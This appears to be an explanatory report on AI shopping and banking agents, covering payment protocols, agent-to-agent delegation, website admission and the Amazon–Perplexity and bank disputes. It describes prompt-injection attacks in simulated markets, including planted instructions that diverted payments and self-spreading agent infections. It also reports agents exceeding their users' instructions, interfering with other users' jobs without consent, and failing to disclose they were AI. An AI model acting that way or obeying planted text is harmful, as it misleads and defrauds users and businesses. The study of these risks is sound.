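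AP2 is still at an early stage. Its published examples run on mock payment providers. In Google's Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which covers a purchase from browsing to delivery, AP2 is an optional extension, active only if both the business and the agent's platform support it. Google expects AP2 to become critical once users delegate whole purchases to agents. ChatGPT Wallet didn't allow such delegation at launch.

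People shop with agents more on some services than on others. DoorDash and Uber have reported few orders from agents, while shopping has become one of the main activities on Muse, according to Perez in *ChatGPT’s new Wallet lets AI agents shop and check out for you*. In a survey of US consumers, half had made a retail purchase with AI's help, but only 24% were willing to let an agent both shop and pay, PYMNTS reported in *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026).

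In Britain, 58% of merchants said they had seen agents make purchases on their platforms, according to The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail*. The association warns that standards for detecting agents are limited, so some of those merchants may be wrong, and others may have missed purchases by agents. Only 41% of merchants were highly confident about the rules on who pays when an agent's purchase leads to a dispute.

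### The banks' warning

On September 22, 2026, six banks published *Building Trust in Agentic Commerce*, PYMNTS reported. The banks were NatWest and ING from Europe, Bank of America and Capital One from the US, Commonwealth Bank of Australia, and New Zealand's ASB. They support shopping by agents but warn that it could increase fraud, scams and disputes. Criminals might take over an agent, impersonate one, or set up a false merchant to deceive one. The banks also worry about agents that ask customers for their card details and type them straight into websites, according to The Straits Times' *AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks, banks warn*.

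The banks also expect problems from agents that work as their providers intended. An agent might steer its user toward a payment method with weaker protection, or toward a product that earns the provider a higher commission, according to Finance.ua's *Банки попередили про ризики покупок через ШІ-агентів*. The banks have a commercial interest in raising this, since they issue cards and would lose business if agents paid in stablecoins. But users would still be worse off if an agent gave up their right to dispute a payment without telling them. The banks want sellers and banks to know when an agent is involved in a purchase, and agents' decisions to be more transparent. They also complain that the present disputes process leaves out some of the companies involved, and they plan a second paper on how to put their principles into practice.

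The payment industry had begun working on some of these problems before the warning. The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay* reports that Visa said in June it would supply OpenAI with a way to identify agents and with card tokens bound to a specific agent. A thief who copied such a token shouldn't be able to use it from another agent. ChatGPT Wallet, which arrived seven weeks after the warning, removes the need to give an agent the card number. OpenAI is also working with the fraud-prevention companies Forter, Riskified, Sardine and Signifyd so that shops' systems can recognize legitimate purchases by agents.

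Steering is harder to address with a payment protocol, because a token or mandate records the option the agent chose but not the ones it rejected. A News reports that OpenAI initially takes no share of purchases made through its wallet, which removes one reason to favor a particular seller. But OpenAI could later earn revenue from the wallet, so users can't rely on this lasting.

Fake merchants have received less attention than fake agents. The Green Sheet reported that Ask Silver, a scam-detection service, found websites posing as established British retailers among ChatGPT's shopping recommendations. PayPal enrolled millions of its existing merchants to sell through AI services, treating membership of its platform as a sign that they were legitimate. AP2 requires the merchant to sign its offer, which proves who made the offer but not that the merchant will send the goods. If the user's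 open mandate names the real booking site, the agent can't use that mandate to pay a copy of the site. The mandate may not give this protection if the user only asked for the cheapest ticket and let the agent choose the site.

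## Letting agents write to people and to other agents

The train errand ends with an email to a colleague. No bank or card network checks the email, and the colleague can judge it only by what it says. A phone call is riskier, because the person who answers may act on it at once. Suppose the railway cancels the train, the agent phones the booking site's help line, and a clerk offers a $150 voucher instead of a refund. If the agent accepts, the clerk needs to know whether the caller was software that might have misunderstood, which customer it was calling for, and whether that customer now has to keep the voucher.

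### Messages and calls to people

In November 2026, Meta began letting paying subscribers have Muse make phone calls for them. Muse finds the number, chooses which details to share, works through the phone menu and waits on hold, according to Tom's Guide's *Meta’s Muse can now handle your phone call chores for you*. It can call only US businesses, and many of them hang up on it.

Someone who answers a call may not learn whether the caller is a person or an AI agent. Engadget's *Meta's Muse can now make calls on your behalf* (2026) describes a call to a Volvo dealership that Matt Schlicht, a Meta employee, shared in October. Muse told the dealership that it was calling on Schlicht's behalf and transcribing the call, but didn't explicitly identify itself as an AI agent. The call took place before the wider release, and Meta had said it would release the feature only with proper disclosures,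 according to Digital Trends' *Meta’s Muse says it’s AI*. Trained people made some of the test calls, and testers didn't always know beforehand that a person would be calling for them. A user arranging a medical appointment might object to that, just as a clinic might object to talking to software.

Disclosure laws cover only some of what the clerk needs to know. The EU's AI Act requires providers to design systems that deal directly with people to make clear that they are AI, unless that is obvious. That duty was due to apply from August 2026. California's 2019 bot law covers only bots that mislead people online about being artificial in order to sell something or influence a vote, so it wouldn't apply to an emailed itinerary. The US Federal Communications Commission ruled in 2024 that AI voices count as artificial voices under its phone rules, so a call using one must state at the start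 who is responsible for it. None of these rules requires the agent to disclose whether it may accept a voucher. The clerk's safest course is to send the offer to the customer and wait for confirmation.

In October 2026, Axios reported that agents had contacted US banks' call centers, according to IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts*. Axios cited unnamed people familiar with the matter. Engadget's *Unauthorized AI agents are reportedly already accessing US bank accounts* adds that the agents did so without specific permission. The reports don't identify any confirmed losses or establish how common such calls are.

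A call center usually identifies callers by what they know, such as a date of birth or a recent payment. An agent with access to the customer's mailbox may know these things, and so may a thief. American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* notes that banks spent years teaching customers to hang up on anyone claiming to be their bank and to call the number on their card. Now banks also have to question who is calling them. DBS's chief executive has asked whether a customer's agent counts as the customer or as a third party, according to The Straits Times' *OCBC blocks AI agents like Muse from transacting on users’ behalf*. From January 2027, Chase's terms for its own accounts will treat an agent's instructions as the customer's if the customer gave the agent access, according to National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI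 Agents*.

Email filters rely heavily on the sender's record, the number of messages sent and similarities to known spam. A hijacked agent writes from a real person's account, so its messages pass the checks on the sending address, and it can word each message differently. Qasim points out in *Securing digital financial assets from AI-driven fraud, a shared mission* that AI also makes impersonation faster, cheaper and more convincing. Even honest agents can overload recipients. If Muse's roughly 2.5 million daily users each had it send two inquiries a day, businesses would receive about five million messages a day, at almost no cost to the senders.

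Muse users can now give their agent its own email address, mainly so they can include it in a conversation without giving it access to their whole inbox. A separate address could also show recipients that an agent is writing, if the address name makes this clear. Chan and colleagues suggest that an agent's internet phone calls include the identity of the person who controls it.

### How one agent gives another a task

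Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open protocol that lets one agent delegate work to another agent whose model, memory and tools it can't see. Google published it in April 2025, and version 1.0 followed in March 2026. In August the protocol moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which also hosts MCP, the protocol that connects agents to tools, according to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026). More than 150 organizations back A2A, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026).

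Suppose the user's agent asks a travel company's agent to find a train. The exchange works as follows, according to Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers:

1. The travel company publishes an Agent Card, a file that gives the agent's name, its owner, its skills with example requests, where to reach it and how to log in.
2. The user's agent looks for the card at a fixed address on the company's website, or gets it from a catalog.
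3. If the company has signed the card, the user's agent fetches the public key and checks that nobody has altered the card.
4. The user's agent obtains a credential, such as an OAuth token, and sends it with its requests. The travel agent checks what this caller may do.
5. The user's agent sends a message, such as "Find a direct train on Friday for under $200." The travel agent either answers at once or opens a task with its own ID.
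6. While the task is running, the travel agent can pause it to ask for information, such as which station the user prefers, or for authorization. The task ends as completed, failed, canceled or rejected.
7. The travel agent returns the result, here a list of trains. For a long task, the user's agent can check back, keep a connection open or have updates sent to an address it supplies.

A request for authorization can pass up a chain of agents. If the travel agent has delegated part of the job to a railway's agent, which needs approval to hold a seat, both tasks pause until the request reaches someone who can decide. Ghumare advises sending any credential directly to the agent that needs it, because every agent in between could read a credential sent along the chain.

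### What A2A leaves to others

The travel company writes its own card, and A2A doesn't check whether the description is true. An attacker can copy a trusted company's card and change only the address, so that work goes to the attacker's agent. Checking the signature against the real company's key prevents this, but an attacker can still sign their own card and hide instructions in the description, which the other agent's model then reads. The developer therefore also has to decide whether to trust the card's owner.

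A2A also doesn't define the limits of an agent's authority. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from a project that develops identity software for agents, notes that the protocol defines how to ask for approval but not what an approval covers, how long it lasts or how to withdraw it. Requests also have no fixed field for the operation. The travel agent has to infer it from ordinary text, which makes a rule such as "may search but not book" harder to check. AGNTCY proposes letting the caller declare the operation, provided the declaration can only narrow the caller's existing permissions.

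The protocol doesn't enforce the result. The status "completed" means only that the travel agent reported finishing the task. If the train doesn't exist, the user needs a contract, a payment system or a court to put things right.

### Agents trading with agents

Microsoft's simulated market, *Magentic Marketplace*, gives an idea of how agents deal with each other when every message arrives safely. Bansal and colleagues let customers' agents search, ask questions and pay, while businesses' agents replied and made offers. They scored each order by its value to the customer minus the price paid, counting a suitable order as worth twice its usual price and an unsuitable one as worth nothing. A meal that usually costs $20 would score $22 if bought for $18, or minus $18 if the restaurant lacked the parking the customer had asked for.

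GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total when the search tool returned the three best-matching businesses, but did worse with an ordinary keyword search. Increasing the number of results from three to 100 reduced the total by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 (with minimal reasoning) and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they could see.

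The researchers suspect that a longer list included more unsuitable sellers, which made the first offer more likely to be bad. In a separate test, agents accepted the first offer 60% to 100% of the time. A provider could counter this habit with a rule outside the model, such as requiring an agent to wait for several offers before it pays.

In these 2025 tests, some sellers planted instructions in their descriptions, including a false warning that a competitor had an E. coli outbreak. Attacks like this often led GPT-4o and two small open models to send all their payments to the attacker. The stronger models mostly resisted.

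### When everyone assumes another agent is checking

Agents can also do badly together when they all work for the same user. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine running the same Claude model. One member managed the project, and the other eight each wrote part of a program.

In one task, the program had to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the first goal meant treating at least 27 people, at an average cost of at least $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to choose which goal to miss.

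The teams sacrificed more patients than the single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's program had a detection rate about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about one and five points for two less capable models. In a second task, building a news recommender that had to balance limiting misinformation against page views, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, compared with 12 to 17 for the others. A provider therefore can't predict a team's behavior from tests of a single agent, or even from tests of a team on another task.

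The researchers attribute much of the sepsis result to diffusion of responsibility, in which each team member leaves a problem to the others. The teams tested the finished program less often, noticed its failures less often, and were less likely to try to fix the ones they noticed. The average gap across all five models fell from 24 points to about four once the analysis took these three behaviors into account. These behaviors explained the recommender result much less well, with a consistent effect only for Opus 4.7.

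Group chats and mutual reviews didn't reliably help. The most reliable fix was to have the manager write down the safety requirements and put one programmer in charge of the whole system's safety, with permission to change anyone's code. But somebody must have the power to appoint that programmer, and agents that belong to different users may have nobody who can.

### One agent each, or one for everyone

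*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested agents in 77 scenarios where different users' requests competed for something they shared. It compared a single agent that served everyone with a team of agents, one per person, that could communicate with each other. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5 in three of the four settings.

| What the users shared | Measure | One agent for everyone | One agent each | One agent each, with the best fix |
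|---|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget | Share of the best achievable value | 64% | 30% | Better than the single agent for groups of 4 or 8 |
| A queue for releasing code | Share of the best achievable value | 92% | 81% | 97% |
| A full clinic calendar | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% | 95.3% |

Each setting needed a different fix. Fixing the budget task took an extra agent to direct the others toward the most valuable work. At the clinic, firmer instructions to book urgent patients the same day were enough. Separate agents can therefore work well, but somebody first has to find out what goes wrong in each setting.

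In the fourth setting, groups shared a food order, a restaurant reservation or a trip, and one member made a specific request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. The single agent honored the request about twice as often as the teams. In 94% to 99% of the teams' completed orders, somebody had sent the request to the agent that placed the order. But the message had reached that agent's model before the agent committed to the order in only 47% to 67% of cases. The researchers then reran the failed orders, blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages. With Opus 5, 73.1% of these reruns succeeded, compared with 45.5% of plain reruns.

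Agents also interfered with each other. In the budget setting, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, so a developer who looked only at the total score would have counted the interference as an improvement. In the group orders, more than half of the Claude teams' runs included an unfounded claim about a person, according to an AI judge that the researchers hadn't checked against human judgment.

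Agents running the same model may also all make the same choice. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents chose between two services that could together complete eight jobs. They wasted less capacity when each agent received a different random number than when all nine received the same one. Thousands of copies of one personal agent could all try to book the same train while seats on the next one stay empty.

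### How an attack spreads

When one agent writes to another, the message can carry a planted instruction. In *Agent Smith* (2024), Gu, Zheng and colleagues simulated up to a million agents that stored images in memory and talked in random pairs. They put a specially altered image into one agent's memory. It made the agent produce harmful output and pass the image to its partners, which then stored it too. Nearly every agent was infected after about 30 rounds.

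The researchers had full access to the small open model that every agent ran, so all the agents shared its weakness. Real networks are more varied, although millions of personal agents may run the same model. Text can spread as well. In *Prompt Infection* (2024), Lee and Tiwari used instructions that told each agent to copy them into its messages to the next agent. Labeling messages from other agents, combined with other defenses, greatly reduced the spread.

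An outbreak grows only if each hijacked agent hijacks more than one other on average. If an attack works on 0.1% of recipients, each hijacked agent has to reach more than 1,000 others for the outbreak to grow, so a limit of 100 messages a day would slow it greatly. The limit protects less well against wording that works on most copies of a model. Restricting handovers to a few set values, as between the searching and buying sessions, blocks instructions in any wording.

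Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that Schlicht launched in January 2026, had a more basic weakness, a misconfigured database that exposed millions of login tokens, along with email addresses and private messages, according to CX Today's *When AI Agents Take Actions*. An attacker could have used the tokens to take over any agent's identity on the site. The security company Wiz examined the database and found about 17,000 human owners behind 1.5 million registered agents, or about 88 each. People could also post while posing as agents. Screenshots of Moltbook conversations are therefore weak evidence of how agents behave among themselves.

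### Channels, reputations and commitments

Any remedy also has to withstand people who run many agents, as on Moltbook, with its 88 agents per owner. If new identities are free, one person can pose as a crowd, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. Agents with different owners can also collude against other people.

As one remedy, Chan and colleagues propose agent channels, which separate agents' traffic with a service from everyone else's. A bank with a separate phone line for agents would know that callers on it were software, and could close the line during an attack without cutting off its human customers. To stop one person from calling with a thousand agents, the bank would also have to limit calls per verified customer, using logins or agent IDs.

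A channel gives investigators one place to look for collusion, but agents may be able to collude without communicating. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer found in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) that pricing agents could settle on prices above the competitive level without anyone telling them to.

A reputation system records how an agent has treated others. Suppose a seller's agent can gain $50 by cheating on one ticket. If a new name is free, the agent can cheat, drop its name and come back with a clean record. Buyers can discourage this by distrusting newcomers enough that starting again loses the agent more than $50 in business, but honest newcomers then lose that business too. Friedman and Resnick analyzed this loss in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001) and suggested that a trusted intermediary could issue each person a single name that they can't replace.

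That would stop one owner from creating many fake reviewers, but real owners could still praise each other. Counting only reviews of paid orders makes this more expensive. If each order costs $2 in fees, a thousand false reviews cost $2,000, which a large seller might still be willing to pay.

Commitment devices, which Chan and colleagues also propose, enforce promises between agents. For example, the travel company could leave a $50 deposit with a third party, which pays it to the user if the ticket turns out to be invalid. Easily created identities weaken this measure least, because a cheat loses the deposit under any name. The third party must be able to check the promise, so a deposit could cover a promise that the ticket is valid, but hardly one that it is for "the most suitable train". Deposits don't prevent collusion and could even strengthen it. Rival sellers' agents could each put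 down a deposit that they lose if they undercut an agreed price. A court would refuse to enforce that agreement, but software that pays out automatically would enforce it unless somebody had built in a way to stop it.

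## Deciding which agents a website or bank should admit

The company behind the booking site can refuse the user's agent. It may lose a sale by doing so, but admitting the agent may expose a customer's account to a program that the company can't inspect. The company also has to tell agents like this one apart from crawlers, which copy pages in bulk and never buy anything.

### Crawlers and customers' agents

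Suppose the booking site has 200,000 pages, one for each combination of route and date. A crawler that refreshes its copy every day loads all of them. A customer's agent loads perhaps 20, so it would take 10,000 customers' agents a day to create the same traffic, and some of those customers would buy tickets.

Published traffic figures often combine chatbots and browser agents. Gavoyannis, in *A Step-by-Step Look at How AI Agents Browse and Act on Websites*, puts AI traffic at more than 50 billion website requests a day, a figure that includes both chatbots such as ChatGPT and the browser agents built on them. Most merchants can't count agent visits themselves, since only 23% can clearly identify AI-driven traffic, according to PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra’s Poppy Lets Customers Set Limits for AI Agents*.

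JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, received 1.89 billion requests for customer data in June 2025, or about 730 a second, from companies such as Plaid that connect apps to bank accounts. Customers' own activity prompted only 13% of these requests, according to an internal memo that CNBC saw and the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan described. The companies sent the rest for purposes such as analyzing users or developing products. The bank was preparing to charge for access when it compiled these figures, so it had a reason to emphasize the load.

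Plaid sent more than half of the requests and faced fees of up to $300 million a year. At June's volume, that comes to at most about 2.6 cents per request. A fee that small would hardly discourage a customer from checking a balance, but it would give Plaid a good reason to send fewer background requests.

An operator that only wants to protect its servers can set a rate limit. A limit of 60 pages a minute would not slow an agent comparing fares, but a crawler would need more than two days to copy the 200,000 pages. The crawler can get around the limit by spreading its requests over many network addresses, so a limit works better when the operator can tie it to an account or a signature.

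The operator can also charge agents for access. Akamai says it can recognize an agent's request and redirect it to a separate "Agent Site" run by its partner TollBit, where the website's owner sets the rules and a price per request. Charging suits a newspaper, which may lose a reader when an AI system answers from its article. A booking site has less reason to charge customers' agents for looking at fares, since it wants those customers to buy, but it could charge for copying the whole price list.

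A separate interface can make agents cheaper to serve. Cloudflare's *Building an open Agentic Internet* describes two tools for this. Markdown for Agents sends a page as lightly formatted text, which uses less bandwidth and fewer tokens, and WebMCP lets a site offer agents functions to call instead of buttons to click. A Romanian grocery store already offers such functions, according to TinyFish, a company that sells web-agent tools. Muse takes structured data from shops on the Shopify platform and uses its browser elsewhere. The e-commerce analyst Kaziukėnas, quoted in PPC Land's *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp*, expects most site operators to block agents that browse and thinks the lasting solution is an interface built for agents.

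*OpenPort Protocol* (2026), a proposed specification for agent interfaces, argues that deciding what each agent may do is harder than building the functions agents use. It calls for giving an agent only the rights it needs, keeping each customer's data separate, and letting the operator withdraw access and review a complete record of the agent's activity.

### A separate answer for each step

Maynard argues that most of the trouble comes from companies that either admit or block an agent across their whole site. The same agent may be welcome on one page and dangerous on another. Even on a single page, whether it is welcome can depend on what it does. Akamai's *Agentic AI Is Here* compares a customer whose AI bot books one table at a restaurant with one whose bot books every table within seconds. The restaurant would want to refuse the second customer however well the bot had identified itself.

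For the booking site or a bank, a graded policy might look like this:

| Step | Evidence to ask for | Cost of wrongly blocking | Cost of wrongly admitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browsing | None below a rate limit; a signature above it | The customer buys elsewhere | Extra load, a copied price list |
| Logging in | The agent's signature and the customer's recorded consent | A paying customer can't use their chosen tool | A thief with a stolen password takes over the account |
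| Reading the account | A read-only token that the customer can cancel | The customer has to copy out figures by hand | Private information leaks |
| Changing the account | A token for that kind of change, or the customer's confirmation | The customer makes the change in person, perhaps too late | Canceled trips, or a new contact address that helps a thief later |
| Moving money | The customer's approval of the payee and the amount | A missed fare or a late bill | A loss that nobody may be able to recover |

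How strict each step should be depends on how much a business would lose by refusing an honest agent and by admitting a fraudulent one. Suppose a shop earns $20 from an honest order and loses $200 on a fraudulent one. It then profits from admitting unidentified agents to its checkout as long as fewer than one order in 11 is fraudulent. Suppose a bank gains $1 worth of customer loyalty when it lets an agent pay a bill, and loses $5,000 on a fraudulent transfer. It profits only if fewer than about one transfer in 5,000 is fraudulent. With these invented amounts, the shop and the bank could agree on how likely an agent is to commit fraud and still sensibly make opposite decisions about admitting it.

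Letting agents browse freely would cover most of their visits. TinyFish cites early data from online shops in which 2.31% of agents' visits went straight to checkout. A shop can also treat checkout separately when an agent uses Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, because the signed request indicates whether the agent is browsing or paying (AAIF, *How Does Agentic Commerce Work*).

An agent's identity is only part of the evidence for deciding whether to admit it. CMOtech UK, reporting on Akamai's work with identity companies, describes checks on whom an agent represents, what it may do and whether its actions match. Akamai warns that criminals can use a verified agent to try stolen passwords or test stolen card numbers, so the operator needs to limit actions even for agents it recognizes. These limits are also the only part of the policy that works on the many visitors it can't identify. For example,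 a cap of five tickets per customer per day applies equally to a person, a signed agent and an unsigned one.

Some new protocols would supply the missing evidence. With Private Access Control Tokens, which Cloudflare announced with Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify, a site that already knows a customer can issue an anonymous token vouching for them, which the customer's agent can show at another site. The Personal Agent Protocol, or Poppy, from Meta and the customer-service company Sierra, has an agent identify itself to a business and lets the customer choose whether the agent may view the account, make changes or both. OpenAI, Visa and 33 others have joined as design partners. In a live demonstration, Muse used Poppy to get a mortgage preapproval letter for an executive at the lender Rocket from Rocket's own agent. Rocket was a willing partner, but the largest disputes have involved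 companies that did not want to admit the agent.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Before Perplexity released its Comet browser, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products were not allowed to use the Amazon store. Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon recognize and block Comet's shopping assistant, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. Amazon also says that the two companies had agreed in 2024 to pause shopping by agents and that Perplexity broke the agreement by disguising the assistant as an ordinary Chrome browser, according to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*.

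Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the US anti-hacking law of 1986, and a similar California law. Both sides accepted that customers had let the assistant into their accounts, so the dispute was over whether Amazon's refusal overrode that permission. Amazon had a precedent in its favor from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (Jones Day, 2026) explains that in a 2016 case between Facebook and the start-up Power Ventures, the court held that a platform can withdraw a third party's access even if users have granted it.

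On March 9, 2026, the trial court issued a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues, barring Perplexity's agent from the password-protected parts of Amazon's store. The judge found that Amazon would probably win because it had not authorized the access, even if its customers had. Within about a week, two Ninth Circuit judges suspended the order until the court could hear an appeal, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported.

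The appeal judges first considered who was accessing Amazon's computers. When a customer tells Comet to buy something, the assistant sends Perplexity screenshots of the browser on the customer's own machine. Perplexity's servers send back instructions, and the customer's browser carries them out, so Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. On August 4, the court ruled that the customer accesses the site and the assistant is a tool, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*. Power Ventures was different because its own systems had caused messages to be sent directly on Facebook. Since Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers, the judges didn't have to decide whose permission counted, and they threw out the injunction.

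They also worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary shoppers to prosecution, because the CFAA is a criminal law and the theory would make using an agent against a site's wishes illegal access.

Amazon's evidence of harm didn't persuade the court either. Amazon had argued that the assistant might not pick the best price or product, but offered little evidence that it endangered Amazon's security. Bristows, a British law firm, wonders whether the judges would have been more receptive if they had heard the case after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Amazon asked for a rehearing by a larger panel, calling the assistant "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court refused on September 10, and none of its judges had asked for a vote on the request.

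The judges decided only whether Amazon was likely enough to win to justify an injunction, and the lawsuit continues in the trial court. They wrote that they were not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). They left Amazon free to enforce its terms of service against its customers and to bring other claims against Perplexity, such as breach of contract.

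Contract claims can succeed where claims under the anti-hacking law fail. The data company hiQ won a Ninth Circuit ruling that copying LinkedIn's public pages was not hacking, but the trial court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban. Amazon is in a more awkward position. IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* points out that Amazon's provisions on agents are addressed to the customers who use them, not to companies like Perplexity. Suing those customers could drive them away.

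The court also left open what happens if a provider controls its agent in such a way that the provider itself enters the site's servers. Lawyers at Cooley and Ropes & Gray conclude that an agent running on the customer's computer is legally safer for its provider than one running in the provider's cloud. This gives providers an incentive to run agents on customers' computers. Unfortunately, sites are less able to recognize Dots there, because Dots sign their requests only in the cloud.

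### Amazon's block of Muse

Amazon asked Meta to remove its store from Muse, and Meta refused, according to Maynard. On September 20, 2026, twelve days after Muse's launch, shoppers who sent the agent to Amazon began to see a notice that an unauthorized AI agent violated the conditions they had accepted.

Amazon couldn't have used robots.txt to refuse Meta's agent, Muse, by name. A rule for a specific visitor identifies it by its user-agent string, and Amazon didn't have one for Muse. Meta's documentation lists five crawlers, but not Muse. Muse drives a real browser, so its visits look like an ordinary customer's. Amazon's general rule for unnamed crawlers already disallowed the cart and sign-in pages. Muse couldn't have bought anything if it had followed that rule, but compliance is voluntary.

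Amazon gave three reasons for the block, which Search Engine Journal (2026) examined:

- Meta never told Amazon that Muse would use the store. Amazon thinks that agents buying for customers should operate openly and respect a company's decision not to take part.
- Muse doesn't identify itself. Meta had said as much at launch, when it wrote that Muse's browsing "will appear as your activity".
- Muse "appears to capture and store customer credentials", a possible danger, in Amazon's view, to shoppers' privacy and security. Amazon published no evidence for this, and Meta had described its handling of passwords at launch.

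The third complaint depends on what "store" means. Muse's virtual machine holds the customer's password, which is what Amazon objects to, but Meta says the agent can't read it because Sentinel adds it to a request only as the request leaves the machine. Search Engine Journal had found no independent check of Meta's design by September 22, and shoppers can't verify Meta's claim from outside.

The complaint about identification would be more convincing if Amazon admitted agents that identified themselves. On September 22, Amazon's robots.txt disallowed 99 named agents, including Google's shopping agent, from the entire site. Meta had little reason to think that Amazon would have admitted Muse, rather than added it to the list, if Muse had identified itself. Amazon does apply a version of its rule to its own Buy for Me agent, which shops at other companies' sites, identifies itself and lets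 brands opt out.

Amazon was able to recognize Muse without a name, and hasn't explained how. A small shop may not be able to do the same.

The August ruling doesn't clearly protect Meta, because Muse runs in the cloud, not on the shopper's computer. A machine that Meta supplies contacts Amazon directly, which is close to the situation the judges declined to rule on. Meta could reply that it describes this machine as the user's own dedicated computer and that the user gives the orders. No court has ruled on that argument. Amazon has so far relied on its terms of service.

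Admitting agents could also reduce Amazon's advertising revenue, which is $68.6 billion a year, nearly 10% of its total revenue. Much of it depends on people seeing sponsored products that an agent may skip. Herrera (2026), in *Meta and Amazon discuss ending Muse shopping bot blockade*, reported on November 25 that Meta and Amazon were discussing a deal, citing people familiar with the talks. The main issues were advertising and how Muse would show search results. According to these people, Amazon's executives also fear that agents will weaken the company's relationship with its customers. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, had said publicly that Amazon might admit outside agents if they offered a "fair exchange of value". Both companies declined to comment on the talks, and it was unclear whether they would reach an agreement.

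Blocking Muse has probably cost Amazon little so far. If a quarter of Muse's 10 million account holders had each made one $200 purchase, they would have spent $500 million across all shops. Even if Amazon had lost all of those sales, the loss would be less than 0.1% of its yearly revenue. The cost will rise if agents become a common way to shop. Morgan Stanley estimated in 2025 that agents could account for 10% to 20% of US online spending by 2030. Amazon already has an arrangement with Meta that it could build on. According to Tyagi's *Amazon, Meta Reportedly Discuss Restoring Muse Shopping Bot Access*, Facebook and Instagram users have been able to buy Amazon products without leaving those apps since 2023.

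### What the banks did in October 2026

Banks were next to state their positions. On October 13, JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told analysts that the bank would not let in "just any outside agent" because the risk to customers and the bank was too great. A spokeswoman confirmed that JPMorgan doesn't let third parties obtain customers' banking credentials and log in for them, according to Cybernews' *JPMorgan blocks outside AI agents from customer accounts*. Other institutions also made statements that week.

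Much of the alarm came from news reports that relied on unnamed sources. On October 22, Axios reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that banks were finding agents inside customers' accounts and that some of the agents seemed to act beyond their users' instructions. Reuters then reported, citing two unnamed people, that major banks were blocking such agents. The table lists information from unnamed sources separately.

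| Institution | What it said on the record | What the press reported |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Outside agents may not log in with a customer's credentials | It was among the banks dealing with agents inside accounts |
| Citigroup | Third-party agents may not log in to accounts or transact on its digital platforms | It had taken steps against unvetted agents |
| Bank of America | It is working with AI providers to ensure that a person authorizes money leaving an account | It was restricting agents' access to accounts |
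| Morgan Stanley | It had not observed rogue agents on its platforms | It had begun blocking third-party agents |
| Charles Schwab | It blocks unauthorized agents, including Muse | Little beyond its own statements |

Named sources describe a smaller problem than unnamed ones do. Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, put the number of blocked attempts in the "tens and twenties" each week, according to IBTimes UK. He thinks the number is low because people aren't yet using agents that way in their financial lives, according to Hindustan Times' *Major US banks take steps after report*. Neither Axios nor Reuters identified a customer who had lost money. A customer may have chosen to share the login with an agent found "inside an account", and a banking source told Reuters that the agent's activity isn't automatically unauthorized in that case, according to Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI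 agents from accessing customer accounts*.

The banks make much the same distinction as the graded policy, between reading an account and moving money. JPMorgan and Citi still allow limited read-only access through approved open banking connections, and Schwab is building connections that let agents check balances and do research but not move a client's money. Wells Fargo chose not to block agents. Its terms, in effect since November 24, make the customer bear the risk of using one, according to National Law Review.

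The security argument for refusing agents that log in with a customer's password is strong, because such a login gives the agent all the customer's rights. A bank that notices a strange transfer also has no way to know whether a thief, a malfunctioning agent or the customer made it.

Banks also have a commercial reason to keep outside agents out. Torsten Slok, Apollo Global Management's chief economist, has warned that agents could move household savings from checking accounts paying about 0.1% to alternatives paying 3.3% to 5%. A customer with $5,000 would gain at least $160 a year. By one estimate, this could cost banks $47 billion a year. JPMorgan is building its own cash sweep, called Smart Cash, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money*. The banks' security concerns may still be sincere, but a customer might ask why the bank's agent is allowed to move the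 money but their own is not.

### The customer's tool and the company's account

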